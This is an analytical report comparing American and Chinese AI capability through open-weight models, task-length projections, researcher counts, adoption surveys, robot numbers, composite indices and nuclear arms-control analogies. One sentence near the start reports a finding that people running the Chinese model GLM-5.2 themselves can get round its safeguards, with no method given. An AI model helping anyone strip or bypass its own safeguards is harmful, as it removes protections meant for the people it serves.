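Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. An American company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If a Chinese developer released an open-weight model better than any American one, American users could download it the same day.

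How to count such a model therefore depends on what is being compared. It is evidence of what its developer can build, so it should count for China in a comparison of research ability. It should count for both countries in a comparison of the tools available to each. On that measure, the United States can use the best model from either country, while China can use its own models and whatever American ones it can access. But downloading a model does not give a country the staff who built it or the chips to run it widely.

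Open weights also shorten the time before an ability reaches everyone else. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also found that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get round its safeguards.

### What a few months are worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If Chinese models follow the same path with a delay of *d* months, their task length is 27 hours divided by 2^(*d*/3.6).

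| Delay | Task length for the trailing country |
|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 4.8 hours |

With a six-month delay, the best Chinese models would therefore handle tasks of about one working day when the best American models handle tasks of more than three. These figures are projected from the American trend, not measured on Chinese models, and someone still has to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time.

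The delay can also shrink while the gap in hours grows. After two more doublings, the best American models would manage 108-hour tasks. If the Chinese delay had fallen from six months to five by then, Chinese models would manage 41-hour tasks, and the gap would have grown from 18.5 hours to 67.

All this assumes that both countries keep improving at the same rate. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. If better models make research faster, a country six months behind today may need more than six months to reach the current American level. scaling01 projected in July that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited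 release, with a range of about nine to 14 months.

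## Talent and deployment as measures of AI strength

Model scores measure what developers have already built. Analysts often judge how a country will do next by counting its skilled researchers or estimating how widely its people and companies use AI. The United States and China each lead on some versions of both measures, and survey estimates of AI use within one country can vary by more than the gap between the two countries.

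### Counting researchers

Most counts of AI talent start with researchers who publish papers at leading conferences such as NeurIPS, an annual machine learning meeting. The analyst decides which of them count as top researchers, assigns each to a country and adds up each country's total. The country can be where the researcher earned a first degree, where the researcher works, or where the employer has its headquarters. Someone who earned a first degree in Shanghai and works in an American company's Beijing laboratory counts for China on the first two definitions and for the United States on the third.

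In a Huxiu essay, the journalist Qiu Bing gave figures for 2024 that show how much the definition matters. About 38 percent of top researchers took their first degrees in China, but about 59 percent worked for American institutions. Chinese employers therefore had at most 41 percent, and probably far less, since other countries employ top researchers too. Qiu described China as producing top researchers and the United States as the place where they gather.

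CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* instead puts China ahead as an employer, with 37 percent of top researchers at Chinese organisations and 32 percent at American ones. The American share is unlikely to have fallen from 59 to 32 percent within a year or two, so the two counts probably use different definitions of "top". One might include only researchers who wrote the most admired papers, and the other everyone who had a paper accepted at a conference.

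CFR adds that if the trend of the past ten years continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States two to one by 2028. If the two countries' combined share stayed at 69 percent, China's share would have to rise to 46 percent and the American share fall to 23 percent, a large change in a short time.

Counts of AI researchers also depend on how they treat papers with several authors. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces The Economist's count of NeurIPS researchers, which assigns each paper to the country where its first author works. This method credits a paper with a first author in Beijing and four co-authors in California entirely to China, while dividing the credit equally would give China a fifth.

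### Movement and what author counts miss

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to the Stanford AI Index as summarised in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. But this figure counts only new arrivals, and the American workforce can still grow if more researchers arrive or graduate than leave. According to the same summary, the United States still leads in attracting talent.

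The fall covers researchers from every country and could have several causes, including American immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that American companies still draw many researchers from China because they offer higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. If he is right, America's advantage in talent depends partly on its advantage in chips, so the two should not be counted as independent.

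Author counts miss researchers who do not publish. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explains that the leading American developers have strong reasons to keep their training methods secret. Most Chinese developers publish details of how their models work. Author counts could therefore miss more of the best American researchers than of the best Chinese ones. They also miss the engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips running and the research that AI systems do themselves.

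A related problem with counting papers and patents is that it favours volume. CIW reports Stanford figures showing that China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1 percent. But American patents receive more than half of the citations made by later patents. MUFG notes that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their applications abroad, so most are reviewed only in China.

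China had 17.8 percent of the world's AI publications and 20.6 percent of citations, while the United States had 7.3 percent and 12.6 percent. These shares suggest that the average American paper receives about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. But the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, so China's lead is no longer only in volume.

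### How many people and companies use AI

Deployment is harder to define than talent. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three estimates of AI use in both countries and finds that they contradict one another. The table adds two surveys of American companies, from NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. It also adds a survey of Chinese professionals from Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026).

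| Who produced it | Date | What it counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | AI use, in North America and Greater China | 57% | 56% |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Economists in the NBER study | November 2025 to January 2026 | Companies that have adopted AI | About 70% | Not covered |
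| US Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | Businesses using AI | 17–20% | Not covered |
| Zhaopin and universities | November 2026 | Professionals using AI at least weekly | Not covered | 97.5% |

China leads in the first row, and the two countries are level in the second. The United States leads in the third by share of people, but China leads by number. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that there are 57.9 million American users and 150.4 million Chinese users.

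The McKinsey survey probably shows about the same total use of AI at work in Greater China and North America. CSIS reports that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China and 15 percent in North America regularly use AI for work, while 31 percent and 42 percent, respectively, use it both at work and privately. The two categories add up to 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America, which match the totals in the table. The first category is therefore probably people who use AI only for work, though it is easy to misread as everyone who uses AI at work.

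The results of the two American company surveys differ by a factor of about four, although the surveys overlap in time. This may be because they treat company size differently, and larger companies use AI more. Suppose an economy has 90 companies with five workers each and ten with 500 each. If nine of the small companies and eight of the large ones use AI, then 17 percent of companies use it, but those companies employ 74 percent of all workers. Different survey questions could also explain part of the gap. A Chinese survey of large companies would make China look far ahead of the United States if compared with the Census figure, but similar to it if compared with the NBER figure.

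The Chinese surveys need the same care. Zhaopin is an online recruitment platform, so its respondents are unlikely to represent the working-age population that Microsoft measured a year earlier. Xinhua, the state news agency, also cites a KPMG survey in which 81 percent of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their technology departments. The comparison figure, 69 percent, is for KPMG's global sample, not the United States.

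None of these percentages measures how much good AI does. The NBER study surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States and three other countries and found that AI's effects on employment and productivity were still small. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports that almost half of 205 executives surveyed in China said AI had returned less than they expected. A country could lead in adoption because its companies had bought many AI tools that they barely use.

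### Whose models people use

Other measures track use by the model's country of origin, wherever the users are. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans 2026), a RAND study, analysed visits to chatbot websites worldwide. In August 2025, American models received about 93 percent of the nearly 8.2 billion visits that month.

Chinese accounts of RAND's work say instead that the Chinese share rose from 3 percent to 13 percent. The American and Chinese figures cannot both be true of August 2025, because an American share of 93 percent leaves only 7 percent for everyone else. The 13 percent was probably an earlier peak. Wang and Siler-Evans found that visits to Chinese models rose by 460 percent in two months, to 5.6 times their starting level. If the Chinese share started at 3 percent, and visits to other models grew at the average rate of about 8 percent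 a month, the Chinese share would have reached 13 percent.

Developers have moved further towards Chinese models than the public has. OpenRouter is a service that gives them access to about 300 models from different companies. According to Huxiu, American models processed 85 to 90 percent of the text handled by the service's seven leading models at the end of 2024, and Chinese models processed almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were level. However, OpenRouter attracts developers who care about cost, and its figures leave out anyone who goes directly to a model's maker, so they are better evidence of a trend than of the size of the whole market.

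China leads in the use of open-weight models. Luong reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that other developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of it. One download may serve millions of people or none, so download counts are weak evidence of how much work the models do. Many of the users are American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. Each of these companies adds to both American deployment and Chinese market share.

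American AI companies earn far more revenue than Chinese ones, according to Dan Wang, but revenue depends on price as well as use. Luong notes that in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20, although both had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. With equal use, OpenAI would have earned about four times as much as Moonshot. Revenue still helps predict how strong future models will be, because it pays for chips and researchers.

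### Robots

China's clearest lead is in factory robots. CSIS counts 2,027,200 in operation in China in 2024, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. According to CIW, China accounted for 54 percent of new installations worldwide that year.

China also has many more people of working age. Microsoft's percentages and CSIS's totals imply about 977 million, compared with 220 million in the United States. That works out to 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people in China and 1.8 in the United States, so China's lead is much smaller per person than in total. The total matters more for judging how much China can manufacture, while the rate matters more for judging how far machines have replaced or helped its workers.

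A factory robot may also have little to do with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that traditional industrial robots use only limited AI, though this could soon change. Japanese and European companies hold about 85 percent of the market for these robots, so China's strength lies more in using them than in supplying them to the world.

Chinese companies are the main suppliers of humanoid robots, which depend more on AI. They accounted for roughly 90 percent of the world's shipments in 2025, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026), but the numbers were small. The best-known models from Unitree and AgiBot sold 5,500 and 5,168 units, which together equal about half a percent of the industrial robots in Chinese factories. Shipments also do not show what the robots do. CIW mentions about 100 AgiBot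 humanoids that run for up to 17 hours a day under remote human control.

### The RAND study of 1,181 companies

In August 2026, RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, which compares 743 American and 438 Chinese companies that develop AI. RAND's researchers compiled the data from public sources in January and February 2026. They did not send the companies questionnaires, although Zhou (2026) called the study a survey in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*.

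According to an abridged translation on Huxiu, the researchers gathered 26,629 candidate companies from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept only profit-making companies with headquarters in either country and direct evidence of developing their own AI, which excluded those that only use or install other developers' models. AI search agents, mostly running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then classified each company's products, customers and methods.

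To check the results, people classified 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers kept only the categories on which people and the AI agreed more than 90 percent of the time. The sample was small for this purpose, because even if all 25 had matched, the true error rate could have been as high as about 11 percent.

The table shows some of the results. The company counts were calculated for this report from the rounded percentages, and one company can appear in several rows.

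| What the company makes, or whom it serves | US share | Chinese share | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Ground robots, including four-legged ones | 16% | 24% | 119 | 105 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% | 14% | 52 | 61 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
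| Defence | 13% | 4% | 97 | 18 |

Chinese developers concentrate more on physical products and American ones on software and professional work. Ground robots make up a larger share of the Chinese sample, although more companies in the American sample build them. In both columns, a start-up counts the same as a giant such as BYD.

The Chinese numbers are probably too low. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) explains that the sources were mainly in English and that fewer Chinese workers have online career profiles. RAND also told its AI screener to reject any company if the reasons for including it contained words such as "possibly" or "seems". This rule would have excluded more companies in China, where less is published about them. The totals of 743 US and 438 Chinese companies therefore do not show that the United States has 1.7 times as many AI developers.

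Missing information also limits what the study can show about technology. Among the companies studied, 28 percent of the American ones and 27 percent of the Chinese ones used the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. But the researchers could not identify the design for 56 percent of the American companies and 68 percent of the Chinese ones.

Military use is the weakest part of the comparison. RAND found a public record of military AI links for 30.0 percent of the American companies and 16.2 percent of the Chinese ones, but considered the Chinese figure too low because China discloses less and gives much of this work to state institutions. A link is also weak evidence of what soldiers use. These figures therefore do not show which country's armed forces have deployed more AI.

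### Where "61 percent against 26 percent" came from

*61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called this contrast "the number behind the real US-China AI divide". It appeared on 21 September, five weeks after RAND's report and about four weeks after the first Chinese translation on Huxiu. Its author, Tian Feng, heads the Thinking Fast and Slow Research Institute, an independent AI think tank. The two percentages match RAND's figures for developers that sell only software and almost certainly come from them.

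These figures describe what developers sell, not how widely either country uses AI. Part of the difference comes from the kind of company in each sample. Conglomerates own 56.6 percent of the Chinese developers and 28.8 percent of the American ones, and AI developed by a carmaker or an electricity company is more likely to involve hardware than AI developed by an independent software start-up. They are good evidence that the two industries have different structures, but a country could have many robot makers and few factories that use their robots.

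### Why wide use might matter most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the best-known argument for deployment in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity across an economy, but only after many industries reorganise their work around them. Ding argues that the greatest gains go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers and technicians, whom a count of top researchers does not include.

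One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in the science-based chemical industry, but American manufacturers spread machine tools and standardised production across many trades, and the American economy pulled ahead. If AI follows the same pattern, a country's lead of several months in building the best model will matter less than how many of its hospitals, factories and offices learn to use a good one.

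Chinese policymakers' emphasis on adoption, which Chan also described to Congress, follows similar reasoning. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them, so his theory does not imply that China will win. CSIS also doubts that China has an advantage in diffusion. For example, Chinese companies have been slow to adopt cloud computing, and this makes it harder to install and update AI across the economy.

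Luong adds an argument about data, based on two feedback loops. In the first, which is digital, cheap open-weight models attract users, who improve them, which attracts more users. In the second, which is physical, factories, warehouses and robots that use AI produce data about real work. Developers use the data to improve their models, and better models make further deployment worthwhile. American export controls restrict chips but do little to stop the second loop. The Chinese government encourages this loop by treating data as a factor of production and allowing companies to list data as an asset in their accounts.

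The first loop has a weak point, because a model that users run on their own computers sends no data back to its developer. The developer benefits only when users publish their improvements, which American developers can then study too. The second loop depends on the quality of the data. Data from two million robots that repeat programmed movements may do little to help a model learn to handle an unfamiliar object. Luong writes only that the advantages "may compound", and China's lead in robots is not yet evidence that they have.

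### Why a lead in frontier models might outweigh it

American developers are betting that much better models will bring larger gains than the wide use of weaker ones. Suppose an American model can do 60 percent of the tasks in an office and a Chinese model 40 percent, while 20 percent of American offices and 40 percent of Chinese offices use AI. AI would then do 12 percent of American office work and 16 percent of Chinese office work. With these models, the American share would be larger only if the Chinese adoption rate were less than 1.5 times the American rate.

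Which advantage matters more depends on how long each lasts. If Chinese developers match each American model within six to nine months, while companies need years to reorganise their work, the country with better adoption will keep its advantage. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a company that already uses one model can switch to a better one without rewiring a factory. Better models may also speed up AI research, which could widen a lead of several months, and they could make deployment easier by adapting software to each company.

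RAND reached a similarly conditional conclusion about robots. China's many robotics companies give it insurance that the United States lacks, in case progress towards stronger AI turns out to require learning in the physical world. That insurance will have been expensive if language models can keep improving without such learning.

Economists could get better evidence by measuring the results of using AI. They could compare output per worker at similar companies in the same industry, some using the newest models and others using models nine months older. A large difference would favour the frontier argument. Ding's argument would be stronger if the age of the model mattered little but training staff and reorganising work raised output a great deal.

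Luong's claim about factory data needs a different test. Researchers could train two robot models with the same amount of compute, giving only one of them data from working factories, and then test both on tasks neither had seen. If the data improved performance only in the factories that supplied it, China would gain little general advantage. If it also improved performance in unfamiliar factories, and more data kept improving the model, China's many deployed robots could give it a lasting advantage even with fewer chips.

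## Combining the AI measures, and the limits of the nuclear comparison

Compute, model scores, talent and adoption are measured in different units, so nobody can simply add them together. A composite index converts each measure into a score, weights the scores and combines them into one number for each country. AI indices rank one country first overall every year, whereas the CIA's analysts declined to name an overall nuclear winner in 1976.

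Four well-known indices disagree on where China stands. Haag (2025) compared them in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve. The United States came first or third in all of them. China came second in Stanford University's, 11th in the World Intellectual Property Organization's, 23rd in Oxford Insights' and 30th in the International Monetary Fund's. Much of the spread arises because the indices measure different things. For example, Oxford Insights ranks governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services, and the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on innovation of every kind.

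The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), part of the Boston Consulting Group, looks at capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute, and concludes that the United States has kept its lead in AI. All six are things a country needs to produce AI, so the comparison leaves out how widely each country uses it.

### How Stanford's index works

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is easier to check because it publishes its weights. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe three steps:

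1. Put each of 42 indicators on a scale from 0 to 100, where the lowest of 36 countries gets 0 and the highest gets 100.
2. Take a weighted average of the indicators within each of eight groups, called pillars.
3. Take a weighted average of the pillars.

In 2023, for example, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the country with the least investment had almost none, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China scores about 12.

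| Pillar | Weight | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | Papers, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 8 | Private investment, new companies, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | AI laws, a national strategy |
| Responsible AI | 2 | Conference papers on safety and fairness |
| Education | 2 | Degree programmes taught in English |
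| Public opinion | 2 | Social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 1 | Balance of men and women among AI workers |

Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them low weights because the data covered too few countries.

With these weights, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023 and China 40.17, a ratio of 1.7 to 1.

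### Changing the weights

Fattorini and colleagues also give scores for two parts of the index. The United States scored 79.20 and China 53.08 on innovation, which combines research and infrastructure. They scored 59.27 and 27.09 on economic competitiveness. If these parts use the default pillar weights, the totals imply that the other five pillars average about 64.6 for the United States and 30.9 for China. The table uses all these scores and changes only the weights.

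| Weights (innovation / economy / other pillars) | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's default (46% / 23% / 31%) | 70.1 | 40.2 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Mostly innovation (80% / 20% / 0%) | 75.2 | 47.9 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Mostly economy (20% / 80% / 0%) | 63.3 | 32.3 | 2.0 to 1 |

The United States leads in each of these three parts, so different weights would change the size of its lead, but none could put China first.

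Changing the weights of single indicators can change which country ranks first. China received nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023, while the United States produced 61 notable models and China 15. Suppose an index used only these two indicators and scored each country as a percentage of the leader's total. With equal weights, the United States would score about 67 and China 62. If patents had 60 percent of the weight, China would lead by about 70 to 60.

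In the full index, a large change in one indicator has little effect on a country's total score. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. Putting those numbers into the 2023 index would raise China's score for notable models from about 25 to 60, but its total by only 1.3 points. Someone who thinks the best models decide everything would find so small an effect absurd.

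### What the index leaves out

Changing the weights cannot add anything the index doesn't measure, so a user who believes that adoption matters most cannot express that view by reweighting. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses using AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. The index also omits factory robots and electricity supply.

The data for China are also weaker. Stanford had figures for 35 of the 42 indicators (83 percent) for China in 2023, and filled most gaps with the median of all the countries. The indicators that come from LinkedIn profiles and online job postings, together with semiconductor exports, which no country had figures for that year, also number seven. If those are the missing indicators, the median supplies a third of China's score for the economy.

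The infrastructure pillar has a similar problem. With semiconductor exports missing, about 70 percent of it depended on the Top500 list of supercomputers. Haag notes that the list relies on countries to report their own machines and that China stopped reporting in 2023.

The tool also omits state investment, which matters more in China. Haag cites research finding that Chinese local governments' venture capital funds put roughly $184 billion into AI-related companies over a decade. Adding the yearly average of $18.4 billion to China's private investment for 2023 would cut the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 8.7 to 2.6. This correction is rough because "AI-related" is a broad category and American public spending would need to be added too.

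Revisions can change the result as much as a change of weights. An August 2024 draft, *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), gave the United States 70.78 and China 36.41 for the same year, 2023. China's score rose by almost four points in the final version. The next edition gave the United States 78.60 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) had also reduced the number of indicators, so the wider gap may not mean that the American lead grew.

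Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes data graphics, gives a breakdown that probably comes from that edition. Research and development, worth up to 27.78 points, contributed 19.15 to the American score and 17.22 to the Chinese one. If these are Stanford's figures, the two countries were close in research, and the United States had three times as many points as China from everything else. Voronoi then added measures of universities, including a count of top AI universities in which China leads 107 to 26, which made the overall result 82 to 59.

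An index that measures something different can reverse the ranking. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building, in which AI runs factories, ports and power systems. It puts China first with 96.0 points and the United States tenth. The top five scores fall between 90.8 and 96.0, so small changes in method could reorder the leaders.

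### Who argues for which measure

In the nuclear debate, hawks tended to cite throw-weight, while doves tended to cite warhead counts. The AI debate has a similar pattern, although people in both the US and China make each argument.

| What they stress | Who stresses it | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and frontier models | Anthropic and Dmitri Alperovitch in the United States; some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also talk about building general AI | Chip export controls in the United States, chip self-sufficiency in China |
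| Adoption and robots | Chinese policymakers and the commentator Tian Feng; Jeffrey Ding and Fierce Network outside China | Putting AI into factories, hospitals and schools, and training people to use it |
| Open-weight models | Many Chinese developers; the White House's AI Action Plan | Publishing models, or paying American companies to do so |

In testimony to Congress published by Brookings, Kyle Chan said that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) mattered, where AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He thought other things mattered too. He supported selective export controls, but he wanted most of the effort to go into electricity, American open-weight models and compute for universities. In his view, the controls slow China in the near term but may speed up the development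 of its chip industry in the longer term.

People in both countries have reasons to favour the measure on which they lead. American chip and model companies gain if Congress treats compute as decisive. A Chinese official who says that adoption matters more also makes China's shortage of chips seem less important. The title of Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, suits a country that is behind in the best-known race, though it may still describe the competition accurately.

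The governments' spending is better evidence of what they believe. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome chip controls, and Chan compared the country's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Beijing would be unlikely to spend so much on chips if it thought compute was unimportant. The White House plan treats the lack of strong American open-weight models as a weakness. Each government is trying to improve on a measure where it trails, which suggests that neither fully believes the simplest version of its own argument.

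### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Compute resembles throw-weight because both measure potential. Soviet designers could use spare throw-weight to carry more warheads, and a country with spare chips can train a better model or run more copies of an existing one. Better methods let a country do more with the same chips, much as smaller warheads let a missile carry more of them. If both countries learn to do twice as much with each chip, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same but the absolute gap doubles.

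Potential turns into capability much faster in AI, however. Adding warheads to a missile required a new bus and a series of flight tests. A company can move chips from serving customers to training a model without building anything, and it can rent more chips. A compute estimate may therefore be out of date within a year, whereas throw-weight indicated potential capability over the next decade.

The H100-equivalent resembles equivalent megatonnage, because both depend on a formula that reasonable people dispute. Choosing an exponent of one-half for large weapons made big Soviet warheads count for less. Similarly, Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. The dispute over chips may last longer, because the best way to compare them depends on how developers train and run models, which keeps changing. Blast obeys stable physical laws, so nuclear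 analysts could at least agree on how far a given pressure would reach.

### Where it breaks down

Nuclear analysts could calculate the outcome of an exchange because they had a list of targets, an estimate of how much blast each could withstand and some idea of what each side wanted to destroy. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Tests of cyberattacks on simulated networks come closest, but real defenders also use AI, and they can repair a flaw overnight, whereas strengthening a silo took years. Even a perfect calculation for cyberattacks would not cover weapons design, medical research or factory output, and nobody knows how to combine them all into a single measure.

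There is also no agreed level of AI capability that counts as enough. McNamara could set such a level for nuclear weapons because extra weapons would have added little to the damage, but the gains from better AI models might keep growing. The argument that nuclear superiority is useless does not apply to AI either, because it depended on each side being able to destroy the other.

A rival can also copy a model, at least in part, by downloading or distilling it. The Soviet Union had to build its own MIRVed missiles, which took it four years longer than the United States. A lead in models is therefore less secure than a lead in warheads was.

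Most AI is civilian and belongs to private companies. A single data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an army, whereas a missile silo has only one use. National totals of compute are therefore a poor measure of military strength. Limits on AI would also do far more harm to civilians than limits on missiles did. Giving up a hundred thousand chips would reduce every service that runs on them, whereas giving up a hundred missiles did no harm to farms or hospitals. Both countries can also gain from AI at the same time, so a higher score for one is not automatically a loss for the other.

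### What an agreement could count

SALT I worked partly because each government could count the other's launchers by satellite and each accepted the other's lead on some measure. An AI agreement would also need a unit that an outsider could count, and the choice of unit would greatly affect which country appeared to give up more. Haag's figures, mostly from the Tony Blair Institute, vary widely from one measure to another.

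| Unit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 5,381 | 449 | 12 to 1 |
| Planned data-centre capacity, 2024–26 | 5,796 MW | 504 MW | 11.5 to 1 |
| Share of known AI supercomputer capacity | 74% | 14% | 5.3 to 1 |
| Cloud capacity (index) | 100 | 35.1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Installed servers | 33.4 million | 21.2 million | 1.6 to 1 |

Data centres are the easiest of the AI measures to find, but their number is the worst one to limit. By these figures, the average American data centre has about 6,200 servers and the average Chinese one about 47,000. Either Chinese data centres are much larger or the count misses many of them. A limit on their number would also encourage both countries to build bigger ones, just as limits on launchers still allowed more warheads on each missile.

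Power is a better unit for large sites, because satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. But a limit on power favours the country with more efficient chips. At Horinger's rate, one gigawatt supports about 476,000 H100-equivalents. A country whose chips did twice as much work per watt would get about 953,000 from the same allowance. Inspectors also cannot tell from power alone whether a site is used for AI or video streaming, or whether it is busy or idle. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was idle.

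Chips are closer to what matters, and few companies make the advanced ones, so inspectors could start at the factories. But they would miss chips already sold, and a chip is much easier to hide than a missile. Washington enforces its export controls with the main manufacturer's cooperation and the power to prosecute smugglers, yet SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests that large numbers of restricted chips have reached China. The governments would also have to decide whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards China's total.

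A limit on training runs would address the most capable models directly. The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Half as many chips could do the same in 180 days, so the size of a run cannot be inferred from the size of a building. A data centre training a model also looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records or machines, which hold trade secrets and customers' data.

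The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, developers can build more capable models each year without exceeding the limit. It would not cover the use of finished models, and a country that downloaded or stole one would not need a training run.

None of these AI measures is as good a unit as the silo was in 1972. The most workable approach would probably combine records tracking chips from the factory onwards, checks of those records against the electrical power of large sites, and inspections to establish what the chips were doing. Even that would miss small hidden sites and chips bought before the agreement, so it could support a loose limit more easily than exact equality.

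### The talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not yet chosen a unit of measurement for AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House statement that the two presidents had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but this name does not define what either side would count.

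*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The United States is therefore already withholding from China the most obvious thing to limit jointly. China has little reason to accept a limit based on its present share of chips, nor does the United States have much reason to help it catch up first.

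The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement covers how AI is used, so counting chips or data centres could not verify it. A weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval.

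The incident channel has a closer nuclear precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before SALT I. The two sides could use it without agreeing on who was ahead.
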